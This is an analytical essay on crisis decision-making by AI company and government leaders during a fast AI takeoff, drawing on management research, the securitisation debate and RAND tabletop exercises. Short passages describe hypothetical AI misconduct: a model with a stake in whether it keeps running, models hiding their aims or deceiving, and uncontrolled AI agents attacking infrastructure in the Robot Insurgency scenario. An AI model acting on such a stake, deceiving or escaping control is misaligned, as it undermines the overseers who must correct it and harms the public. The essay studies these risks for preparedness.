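Paralysis is different because the people in charge are unable to act. In the 1960s the mayor of Amsterdam received increasingly urgent notes about a mob that was turning on a newspaper, but did not mention them to the advisers in the room. At Heysel the cause was organizational. Police officers watched the fighting escalate for 25 minutes because they had no specific orders, could not reach their commander and were not allowed to contact anyone higher. Centralizing decisions in advance could paralyze an AI company in the same way. If pausing a model required the chief executive's approval,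 the company could get stuck while the chief executive was on a plane.

Leaders sometimes recover from paralysis and try something new. Jönköping University's *Why some leadership teams act in crisis* (2026) describes research on Ukrainian leadership teams that were largely unprepared when the war escalated in February 2022. Many were in shock and struggled to act at first, but over time they developed new ways of working. Teams at Israeli companies owned by kibbutzim coordinated quickly in conditions at least as extreme, which the researchers attribute to training and simulation. The Ukrainian teams' recovery suggests that unprepared leaders can adapt, but a takeoff might not give them several months to learn.

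### Which response to expect

't Hart and colleagues propose eight hypotheses in which an organization's response to a crisis depends on how much time people think they have and on how the organization worked before. "Mechanistic" organizations have a formal chain of command and fixed routines, while "pragmatic" ones are built around projects and adjust more easily.

| Time pressure | Earlier structure | Expected among top decision-makers | Expected among staff handling events |
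| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Mechanistic | Further centralization | Paralysis |
| High | Pragmatic | Informal delegation, or passing responsibility to others | Staff act without waiting for permission |
| Low | Mechanistic | Centralization, with rivalry between agencies | Staff carry out existing plans, with rivalry between agencies |
| Low | Pragmatic | Formal delegation and bargaining | Different units act in their own ways and bargain |

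If AI companies are mostly pragmatic, their engineers would improvise during a fast takeoff while their executives lost track of events. If government departments are mostly mechanistic, presidents or prime ministers would gather authority while their agencies waited for instructions. That combination would be awkward, because the people with formal power would be furthest from the people who knew what was happening. But this rests on a guess about how the organizations are structured, and a developer that has grown quickly and added security clearances may be less pragmatic than its reputation suggests.

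The table contains proposals for research. 't Hart and colleagues chose their cases to show that alternatives to centralization exist, so the cases cannot show how common those alternatives are. *Decision Making and Coordinating* (Boin, 't Hart and colleagues, 2016), a later chapter that Paul 't Hart co-wrote, opens by calling top-down command a myth but still notes that many studies find decisions move upward as the scale of a crisis grows.

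Leaders may also have practical reasons to centralize. Bakonyi (2018), in *Why do firms centralise their strategic decision-making during crisis?*, interviewed senior managers at 13 English and Hungarian manufacturers. The firms centralized in recessions to become more efficient, accepting less innovation and flexibility later in exchange for faster decisions and easier communication during the crisis. It is therefore still reasonable to start by expecting centralization at the top of a formal hierarchy, but not among everyone else.

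### Whom a group listens to under stress

Experiments can show whether stress changes who has influence, which is hard to tell from case histories. In Driskell and Salas's experiment, 78 students at a US Navy technical school judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white. Each student gave an answer, saw the answer of a higher- or lower-ranking partner, and then made a final choice. The researchers told some students to expect tear gas and said that only their own final score would count for the team.

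Without stress, students who outranked their partner gave way in about 27 percent of disagreements, compared with about 40 percent under stress. For lower-ranked students, the figure rose from 43 percent to 59 percent. So stress made higher-ranked students more willing to accept advice, contrary to the centralization thesis, but it also made lower-ranked students more deferential. In an AI company, that deference could keep a junior researcher from raising well-founded doubts.

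The task also didn't test whether people seek advice, which is an important part of the problem. The students saw their partner's answer whether they wanted it or not, but an executive can avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it.

*The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* (Gang Xue, 2022) tested the theory with 40 three-person teams, each with a leader, an expert and a member with no power, to see whether influence in a crisis would gather around the leader or the expert. Teams were more likely to name the expert as their most influential member when the expert was competent, and the leader when the expert was incompetent. They tended to make the correct choice in either case.

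This result is a problem for the theory that the powerful will dominate. But the experiment was small, every team had an expert in the room, and the question had a correct answer. In a takeoff, the leader of a company or government would first have to decide who the expert was.

#### Who would be the expert in a takeoff?

Leaders would have several groups to delegate to. The researchers who train the model know best how it was made, the safety team knows how it has misbehaved, and the security staff know who might steal it. Officials may understand a foreign government's intentions better than any of them. These groups could give conflicting advice even if they were all competent.

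Groups seem to identify experts partly by their results. Social Science Space (2011) summarizes an experiment by Golnaz Tajeddin and colleagues on problems whose correct solution is hard to verify. When group members knew how well people had performed, they gradually formed a view of who had expertise, and influence shifted. Coll, Bain and colleagues, in *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?*, likewise found that accurate feedback helped people identify expertise, but that groups suffered when they received feedback and the worst performer was then given power.

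In a takeoff, some experts would be proved right sooner than others. Researchers who predict that a new training method will work may be proved right within days. A safety researcher who warns that a model is hiding its aims might get no confirmation until the model acts on them, and might never get it if the company heeds the warning. Executives who sensibly trusted people with a good record could therefore end up listening mostly to those making the model more capable. This is an inference from the experiments, which did not involve AI companies.

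The AI itself might have the most impressive record. If a model had been right about a thousand programming problems, decision-makers would be tempted to consult it about whether to keep running it. Its record would provide very little evidence about its judgment on that question, and it might have a stake in the answer.

Consulting widely may be especially valuable when a problem is new. A chief executive could invite participation or give directions, and *Participative or directive leadership behaviors for decision making* compares these two styles in experiments with 72 teams in simulated crises. Teams made more accurate decisions in unfamiliar emergencies when their leaders invited participation, and in familiar emergencies when their leaders gave directions. The experiments did not test which style a frightened leader would choose.

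### What remains of threat-rigidity

In a 2025 review in the *Journal of Management*, DeBode and colleagues keep the theory's central idea, the return to familiar responses, but criticize how researchers have used it. Many studies invoke the theory without following its assumptions and core arguments, so its popularity is a poor measure of how well it has been confirmed. DeBode and colleagues want better methods that track rigidity over time and at more than one level, such as a team and the company around it.

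The experiments by Driskell and Salas and by Xue suggest that constriction of control is the weakest part of the theory, at least in small groups. Neither tested whether threatened groups fall back on familiar responses, which the theory also predicts.

The review does not settle which threats produce rigidity, or when, so the theory cannot yet predict whether a frontier developer would react the same way to a rival's progress, a stolen model, a hostile regulator or a model that its staff could no longer control. A company that had rehearsed for a crisis and had money to spare might respond quite differently from one close to bankruptcy.

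Some theories predict that threatened people take bigger risks. The best known is prospect theory, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point and often gamble to avoid a loss. For example, many people would rather toss a coin to lose either $1,000 or nothing than accept a certain loss of $500. A developer that expected to lose its whole business to a rival might similarly release a model it had barely tested.

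Threat-rigidity and prospect theory are easier to reconcile than they look, because an action can be both familiar and risky. Starting a larger training run is routine for an AI company, but during a takeoff it could also be extremely risky. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* separated the aspects of threat that matter in threat-rigidity from those that matter in prospect theory. Threats had the effects that earlier research predicted, but opportunities did not.

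### If leaders see an opportunity

That last finding matters because the leaders of AI companies, who are trying to automate research, might welcome a takeoff. Management researchers have long asked whether established companies adapt better when they see a disruptive change as an opportunity or as a threat. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* describes a recent replication of work on this question and gives digital photography and online bookselling as examples of disruptive changes.

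The objection is strongest for whichever company is ahead. A breakthrough that delights its executives may alarm those at the company in second place, and a government could react either way. The leading company's executives may also go from seeing a chance to win to fearing the loss of their lead if they learn that a rival is three weeks behind.

Even lasting optimism would not guarantee wide consultation. If opportunities do not have the effects researchers expected, there is little basis for predicting that a hopeful leader would ask more people for advice. The objection removes one reason to expect narrowing, but it does not show that leaders would consult more widely.

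### If nobody sees a crisis

A takeoff might also be too gradual to alarm anyone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. That is growth of about 19 percent a year, which is slow only compared with a faster takeoff. People could still get used to it, much as they have got used to each new AI model. The same work notes that AI could advance quickly inside laboratories before deployment, so a takeoff that seemed sudden to laboratory staff could look gradual to the public.

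In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) define a "creeping crisis" as a threat that develops over time, gives warning through smaller events and gets too little attention from the authorities. They add that dealing successfully with an early symptom can make matters worse, because people stop paying attention while the cause remains. Similarly, an AI company that fixed each instance of deception by its models as it appeared might reassure its executives without removing the cause.

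British policy shows some signs of both awareness and delay. The country's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. But the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026 that a separate government register of AI risks includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In March another minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government was preparing for the possibility of "very rapid progress," Parallel Parliament reports. A takeoff would therefore not be a completely unknown danger to British officials, but they might not recognize one as it started.

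#### Late alarm

The best reply to this objection is that slow recognition may only postpone the narrowing. For years, experts warned about organized crime in the Netherlands, but politicians did not make it a priority. In September 2019, someone murdered the lawyer Derk Wiersum outside his home in Amsterdam, and by the next day politicians were calling for a broad response. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard call such moments tipping points in attention. They warn that leaders must then manage the crisis while the public asks why they did not act sooner, and that the blame weakens their ability to respond.

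In a takeoff, delay would also use up the time available for consultation. In Chan and colleagues' growth model, the first four doublings of software quality after full automation take about twelve and a half months, and the next five take less than five months. A government that spent the first year arguing over whether anything unusual was happening would face more change in a much shorter period. Its leaders would be frightened, short of time and worried about blame, and might well keep the discussion among people they trusted.

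If this reply is right, a calm first year would not disprove the prediction of narrowing. But the reply needs its own evidence, because Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard do not say that late recognition leads to fewer advisers, and an argument over blame could just as easily set agencies against one another.

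## The argument that fast, concentrated decisions would be right

Narrowing decision-making does harm only if consulting more people would lead to better decisions without unacceptable drawbacks. In a takeoff, the drawbacks might be too serious. A rival could catch up during the consultation, and each extra person who knew about a dangerous model could leak information. A president or chief executive might then be sensible to keep the group small, even if they did so out of fear.

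Few writers directly defend leaving decisions to a small, secretive group. The case for doing so has to rely on arguments for related measures, such as government control of AI development, tighter security at AI companies and a clear chain of command.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought most of these arguments together in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his influential June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running superintelligence development in some form. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might stay privately owned and work for the government much as Boeing does.

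Aschenbrenner expected the US government to react late and then very quickly, as it did to COVID-19 in 2020. In the chapter, he presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also gives reasons for wanting a government project. He admits the government might not be competent to run one.

The forecast has had mixed results. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by May 2026 most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. The political predictions had mostly failed so far. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided the trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, says the United States is not close to formal nationalization. It says a "soft" version is under way, in which companies stay private but the government gains more say over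 who can use their models and when.

### Speed, secrets, responsibility and bargaining

#### Speed

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness compares managing a takeoff to fighting a war. In its main example, safety tests on the latest model give ambiguous results, and leaders wonder whether to delay the next training run by three months. Then they learn that China has stolen the model's weights and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation, which takes years of evaluations and standard-setting, would not work for such choices.

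This example is a good argument against a slow process, because a small group could choose faster. It is a weaker argument against asking for advice, because the leaders need to know how worrying the test results are and how reliable the intelligence about China is, and the same few people are unlikely to be expert in both.

#### Secrets

Besides the model's weights, leaders would need to protect dangerous knowledge, such as an unpatched flaw in software that hospitals use or a method for making a virus more lethal. Telling fifty reviewers about such a finding is riskier than telling five.

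Harris and Harris (2025) make the security case in *America's Superintelligence Project*, drawing on interviews with more than 100 specialists. They think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. National security professionals described to them a sequence in which an American company gets close to superintelligence, and China then steals what it needs, sabotages the company's further work and gives the technology to its own firms. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (November 2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the companies' security as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to them as a business decision.

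Secrecy can also shut out people who could help. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that AI companies were cracking down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the US government. Harris and Harris conclude that the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the American government does. If so, secrecy has deprived the companies of a source of advice and help without keeping out spies. The claim rests largely on anonymous interviews, and the companies may have changed since.

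#### Responsibility

In *Anthropic and Alignment* (Stratechery, early 2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that elected officials should have the final say over military uses of AI. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Thompson objects that nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, who makes the same point about democracy. Thompson's main argument is that if AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, no government will tolerate a private company that tries to set terms for its army.

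Situational Awareness reaches a similar conclusion. Aschenbrenner says that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time they were tested.

Confusion over who decides has already caused trouble. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that in June 2026 the US government's actions took two leading American models offline worldwide for 18 days. According to the Cairo Review, AI companies, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and the White House appear to have improvised a decision process in a dispute that month over Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A single official with clear authority might have prevented some of this trouble.

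Giving one person responsibility also creates a single point of failure. Harris and Harris want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no individual or group can use superintelligence unchecked. The American chain of command is an odd model for that goal, because the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, treats that arrangement as a warning about the heads of AI companies, and points out that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. Gibbons also notes that a released AI model does harm later, when people misuse it, while a nuclear launch could kill multitudes within half an hour. The nuclear comparison is therefore a weaker reason to let one person decide about a release.

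#### Bargaining

A few people can negotiate in confidence and make offers that a legislature would argue over for months. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness points to the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against others without each other's consent. Aschenbrenner hopes for a similar alliance on AI, along with an offer to share AI's peaceful benefits with countries that give up their own superintelligence projects.

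Dealing in secret is harder with rivals than with allies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence in which each great power threatens to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. To keep this stable, they want countries to state clearly how they would escalate and to let others see into their data centers. A government that hid everything would give its rivals reason to assume it was trying to dominate.

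The same tension appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Karl Mueller lists concealing AI facilities as one way to prevent an attack on them, and greater transparency as one way to reassure a rival who might attack. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that ordinary arms control would be difficult because military and civilian AI look so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. Leaders may therefore need to keep the talks private while revealing more about their AI projects than they would like.

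### Leicht's objection

Aschenbrenner calls a government project inevitable. Anton Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, replies that such predictions help bring about what they predict. Leicht uses "securitisation" to mean moving decisions about AI from civilian and commercial circles to the national security establishment. He argues that when prominent people call this move certain, others prepare for it. Policy groups rewrite their proposals in the language of security, funding follows, and the debate shifts from whether to securitise AI to how best to do it.

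Leicht, writing in March 2025, thought some of the forecasters stood to gain from securitisation. Established developers would acquire government ties that newcomers could not match, and defense contractors would get long contracts. Safety advocates might find that Republicans who would never regulate AI as a commercial product were willing to make it safer as a strategic one. There was little sign of securitisation in Washington at the time. When President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing power for OpenAI, the remarks were almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks.

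Governments have become much more involved since then, which both Aschenbrenner and Leicht could count as support. The process Leicht described has occurred at least once, when Amodei's warning about China was used to argue for state control of his own company. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Stratechery took the comparison literally and argued from it that Anthropic had to accept a subordinate position to the US government.

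But talk was not the only cause. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company withheld it from the public. The Cairo Review argues that this decision conceded the main premise of state control, that some models are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. Intelligence agencies would be interested in a model that can break into computer systems whatever anyone had predicted. Leicht accepts that a large enough advance would make government intervention nearly unavoidable, so the objection is better read as a warning against assuming that this point has arrived or that intervention must be secretive. By July 2026, *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) was warning that future AI risks would be harder to handle ad hoc.

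Leicht warns that once a government has made AI capabilities secret, it can dismiss outside critics on the ground that they have not seen what the systems can do. Critics do give worse advice when they lack the facts, so the government can use its own secrecy as an excuse for not consulting them. Leicht also argues that securitisation is irreversible, because companies and agencies acquire an interest in keeping it. A group that adopted secrecy for a two-week emergency might still be working that way a year later.

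### Deciding, consulting and publishing

Arguments about secrecy often treat three separate choices as one: how few people decide, how many they consult, and how much they publish. A president who decides alone can still consult widely. Publication doesn't depend on the other two choices, because a chief executive could consult nobody and post a full explanation the next morning.

Existing proposals combine these choices in different ways. Harris and Harris consulted widely but blacked out parts of their report before publishing it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the US government should put all advanced AI development into one project, but designs safeguards in case it does. Technical experts on a board would have legal power to approve or block the training of new models. Staff who objected on safety grounds could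 stay anonymous by having a representative argue for them. Such a project could keep nearly everything from the public and still let its leaders hear unwelcome advice.

Even Aschenbrenner wanted to involve more of the government than the Manhattan Project did. A footnote in Situational Awareness says that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, recommends against repeating that, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new AI project's key officials.

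Some arguments for state control do not depend on secrecy. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the US government should seize the AI companies because the public should be sovereign over such a dangerous technology. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) call for public ownership so that AI serves democratic values instead of profits. Stratechery argues that elected officials should have the last word on military uses, but it also favors open-source models that anyone can download.

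Who decides, who advises and what is published are separate choices, and little of the case for concentrating decisions is a case against taking advice. Clear responsibility requires few deciders, but it also requires publication at some point, since voters cannot judge a decision they never hear about. Bargaining calls for a small negotiating team, but that team can have many advisers. The need to protect secrets is mostly a reason to publish less and to choose advisers carefully. For example, a June 2026 executive order offers the US government an early look at new models above a classified threshold, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The public cannot read the threshold, but its secrecy does not show how many experts helped to set it.

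That leaves speed, and the leaks that consultation itself might cause, as the main reasons to ask fewer people.

### When wide counsel is worth the delay

A simple model can show how speed and leaks weigh against better advice. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Wide counsel is better when

(p_narrow − p_wide) × L > c × t + s

Here p_narrow is the chance that a small group makes the wrong decision by itself, and p_wide is the chance that it makes the wrong decision after consulting widely. L is the loss from a wrong decision, c is the harm from each day's delay, t is the number of extra days that consultation takes, and s is the expected harm from leaks. The left side is the harm that consultation prevents on average, and the right side is the harm it is expected to cause through delay and leaks.

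Suppose that wide counsel lowers the chance of error from 0.30 to 0.20 and that a wrong decision costs 1,000 units. The benefit of consulting is then 100. If leaks cost 20, the result depends on the pace of events and the length of the consultation:

| Situation | Cost per day (c) | Extra days (t) | Benefit | Total cost | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's pace | 4 | 14 | 100 | 76 | Wide counsel |
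| Ten times the pace | 40 | 14 | 100 | 580 | Narrow counsel |
| Ten times the pace, after preparation | 40 | 1 | 100 | 60 | Wide counsel |

In the second row, a small group is clearly the better choice. Even if the advisers removed all chance of error, the benefit would be 300, far less than the loss from the delay. The loss from a mistake would have to exceed 5,800 units for a two-week consultation at that pace to be worthwhile. That is possible, since a takeoff might raise the stakes as well as the pace. But losing to a rival might also be a catastrophe, in which case c would rise too.

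The third row shows why preparation matters. At ten times the pace, wide counsel is the better choice if it takes less than two days. A partial precedent for such a reduction is CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials ahead of all other messages. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a declassified report which found that, in its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The same proportional cut would shorten a 14-day consultation to about a day and a half. However, CRITIC only sped up messages. Advisers would still need time to think and disagree, which may be harder to shorten.

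Leaks could reverse the result at any pace. If s were above 100, no amount of preparation would make wide counsel worthwhile in this example. But s depends heavily on what leaders share. An expert judging whether a model is deceptive needs test results and perhaps a supervised session with the model, but seldom a copy of its weights. Aschenbrenner's plan would also put a few hundred researchers at a secure site. Many of them could be advisers who already knew the secrets, although they would all depend on the project for their jobs.

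#### When delay is useful

A day's delay could do more good than harm. Suppose that each day lets a rival do 4 units of damage but lets safety researchers prevent 6. Then c is −2, and a 14-day consultation prevents 8 more units of damage than it causes, even after counting leaks, so consulting would be worthwhile even if the advisers contributed nothing.

But that is an argument for waiting, and a small group can wait too. If it would have paused for the same 14 days anyway, the delay no longer counts against consultation. Consulting widely then brings a benefit of 100 and a loss of 20 from leaks, so it is clearly better. Aschenbrenner's three-month pause could be such a case, because leaders who had already decided to stop training would have plenty of time to ask for advice.

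Experts disagree about whether delay helps. In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the long uncertain period before very capable AI arrives is the main danger, because states may misjudge one another, and that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. If Brundage is right, c is lower than leaders in a race would suppose, and might be negative. If Kreps is right, c could be higher, but her argument concerns years of uncertainty and has little bearing on a two-week pause. It also depends on transparency, so it does not support a secretive group.

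#### When a small group misjudges itself

The model also requires known chances of error, and the small group would usually have to estimate its own. At today's pace, consultation costs 76, so the group will consult only if it estimates its own chance of error at more than 27.6 percent. The true figure in the example is 30 percent. A group that guessed 27 percent would refuse outside advice and believe that the calculation supported its choice.

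It could make the same mistake about its rivals. If it thought it would lose 10 units for each day of delay when the real figure was 4, consultation would appear to lose it 160 units and seem clearly not worthwhile. Leaders could also consult too much. But a group that has stopped hearing from outsiders is less likely to discover that it has been too confident, much like Hermann's leaders who lost their feedback.

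## What people did in simulated AI crises

Nobody has been through a fast AI takeoff, but several hundred groups have simulated an AI crisis in tabletop exercises, where participants play decision-makers and talk through their choices. In the exercises with published results, players mostly wanted more information and more partners than they had, which is not what threat-rigidity predicts. However, the organizers were mainly looking for gaps in government preparation, and narrowed decision-making could easily go unnoticed in an exercise designed for that purpose.

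### The exercises and their players

The largest series of exercises is "Day After AGI", run by RAND, a nonprofit American research organization. Each exercise opens with a sudden crisis on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In the basic format, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. They meet for two hours and need no preparation. An expert briefs them, a facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the group discusses courses of action drawn up by its fictional staff. After the players settle on advice for the president, the crisis usually worsens in a second round.

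Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out to 13 or 14 people per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has now run hundreds of simulations.

RAND has published its findings in separate reports, most of them on a single scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers a race with China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers an attack by AI agents that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a pandemic, and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers economic disruption. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety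 and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exercise that RAND's European branch ran with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The main game from outside RAND is Intelligence Rising, whose facilitators describe four years of play in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024).

| Exercise | Size | What the players faced |
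| --- | --- | --- |
| Two Moonshots | 6 runs | China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months; then an American company says it has AGI and asks for government support |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 runs, 50 players | An unexplained cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles; a week later, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it and are still spreading |
| Viral Uplift | 10 runs, 119 players | An AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons |
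| European exercises | 3 runs, 15 to 20 senior officials in each | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks; then a rival model appears that is just as capable, has few safeguards and is free to download |
| Economic disruption | 26 runs | AI upends the economy and threatens social order |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 games, almost 200 hours | Governments and technology companies race to build AI that would transform the world |

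Most of these games put players in government, but in the scenario in Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), they play business and civil society leaders. Cyber Surprise is another RAND scenario in the same series.

The players were often not the kind of people they were playing. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of whom played in the same run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and in one run nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The European exercises are better evidence of how real officials behave, because everyone who played a minister was a senior official.

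### Whom players wanted to involve

All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted international cooperation, including with China, and thought a private channel to Beijing would help if the government set it up before a crisis. They also wanted to work with the companies that make and run robots, vehicles and other networked machines. Many players pointed out that most AI expertise is in private companies, so the government might need AI developers' help to understand the attackers.

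Every group wanted to know who was responsible and whether more attacks were coming. In the second round, they tried to work out the AI agents' goals and said they needed to better understand such a system's motives.

This is weak evidence against narrowing under the test for restriction of information. Players could ask to talk to Beijing without having to arrange the conversation, wait for a reply or worry about what China would learn from it. They also wanted most of these partners for their help rather than their opinions, and a committee can coordinate with many organizations without letting any of them question its plan. For example, China could lock down its networks, and manufacturers could switch off their robots.

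Players' willingness to cooperate with China also depended on whom they blamed for the attack. They considered an attack by China an act of war that called for a forceful response, including steps to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If AI agents had acted alone, players wanted to work with China quickly to stop the spread. They did not think the government could do both. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favor more aggressive action.

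In a real crisis, then, a wrong guess in the first few hours might shut out the partner whose help the government needed most.

#### Relying on one company's account

The European players had too few sources of information from the start. The fictional model, FlowGPT, came from a company that their own government had publicly backed and funded. They had no reliable way to test the model themselves, so they depended on the company's voluntary risk assessments, which might have been biased.

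The officials had only ever had one source, and they asked for independent experts who could evaluate a model. This differs from the restriction of information in threat-rigidity, where frightened people stop using sources they already have. A government with only one source could be just as badly informed, and calming its ministers would not help.

#### What they would disclose

Officials in the European exercises discussed whether to share intelligence about the attacks with only a few trusted countries or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. They preferred giving specific, practical information to the members of the public most at risk over issuing broad warnings or staying silent.

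Two of the four Robot Insurgency groups discussed the public's reaction. At first they mainly wanted to keep panic from disrupting their response. Once they knew that AI agents were behind the attack, some players thought civilians should help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others objected that people might smash equipment the country would need for its recovery. The groups agreed that the government needed a plan for talking to the public, but disagreed about what it should ask people to do.

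The European scenario also gave ministers a reason to keep quiet, because any action against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee a company it had supported. Shamir and colleagues do not report that anyone proposed a cover-up, but the officials playing the two-hour game did not have to worry about their careers or the next election, as real ministers would.

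### Who would decide

These exercises are a poor test of constriction of control, because the organizers assign the decision to top officials before play begins. For example, a player cast as a cabinet secretary cannot take a decision away from an agency that no player represents.

The best evidence comes from Two Moonshots. Players disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage over the others, and those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response. Predd and colleagues write that this response would have required "short-circuiting" the US government's traditional processes.

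That resembles constriction of control, but fear may not have caused it. These players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, and a calm person could also conclude that the usual procedures were too slow. Skipping procedures also doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people take part in the decision. A president could bypass a month of paperwork between departments and still meet with 20 experts that afternoon.

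Players who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. All players had read the same intelligence reports, so the reports alone did not determine what each player wanted. Players' prior beliefs about AGI may have mattered more than any stress the game caused.

In the European exercises, the problem was closer to indecision. Nobody had agreed in advance when a series of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis, and officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They wanted thresholds for this set beforehand. The officials' response resembled the cases of not deciding that 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin collected more than it resembled a leader taking control.

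### Which responses players chose

Robot Insurgency has one of the clearest examples of a familiar response. Players wanted to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure before the attackers reached it but did not know what to disconnect. They turned to the US Department of Homeland Security's existing list of critical infrastructure sectors, which officials had not written with rogue AI agents in mind. Then they asked for more detail about which systems were most at risk and how to protect them. Threat-rigidity would predict that players would turn to the list but not that they would ask for more detail, because by then they had noticed the list's limits and were no longer using it out of habit.

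Players also wanted ways to deter hostile countries from taking advantage of the crisis, a traditional aim of defense policy, and new rules of engagement for an opponent that operates mainly in computer networks. Every group wanted to attack the AI agents but was unsure how. Ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

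In all four runs, at least some players argued that defending against AI attacks would take more AI, and they wanted a plan to continue AI research and development during the attack. They may have been right, but developing AI is also what the industry already does, and in this scenario, AI that people could not control had caused the disaster. A real committee would need to ask whether the new defensive systems could fail in the same way. A familiar response like this could be dangerous in a takeoff, although Smith and colleagues give no evidence that players proposed it without thinking.

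In Two Moonshots, players often recommended investment and looser energy regulation, both of which governments have used for decades. They also suggested letting AI companies use sensitive or even classified data, which would depart more from past practice. The Viral Uplift players gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, an established public health measure that is probably a good one whether a person or an AI system designed the virus. These players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, so they evidently considered more than one approach.

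It is hard to know how many of these ideas came from the players, because RAND gave each group a set of options. In its summary of the Robot Insurgency scenario, the government is already considering military action and a shutdown of digital systems. Players who discussed either one may simply have been doing what the organizers had asked.

#### The missing plans

Players in several exercises asked for plans that did not exist. Those in Robot Insurgency wanted to find, track and shut down infected systems, but said the United States had neither worked out how to do this nor built the means. The Europeans lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. Sytsma reports that players in the economic games also named playbooks they would need.

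However, RAND had set out to learn which playbooks players thought the government needed, and its notetakers also recorded needs that players only implied, so almost any group would have produced a list. The players' specific complaints are more convincing than their general wish for a plan. In all four Robot Insurgency runs, players doubted that the country could carry out a large-scale shutdown, and if former officials don't know of a way to do it, there may not be one.

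The lack of plans for these crises doesn't show whether leaders would fall back on an old plan, as threat-rigidity theory predicts, or invent a new one.

### Games that include companies and AI systems

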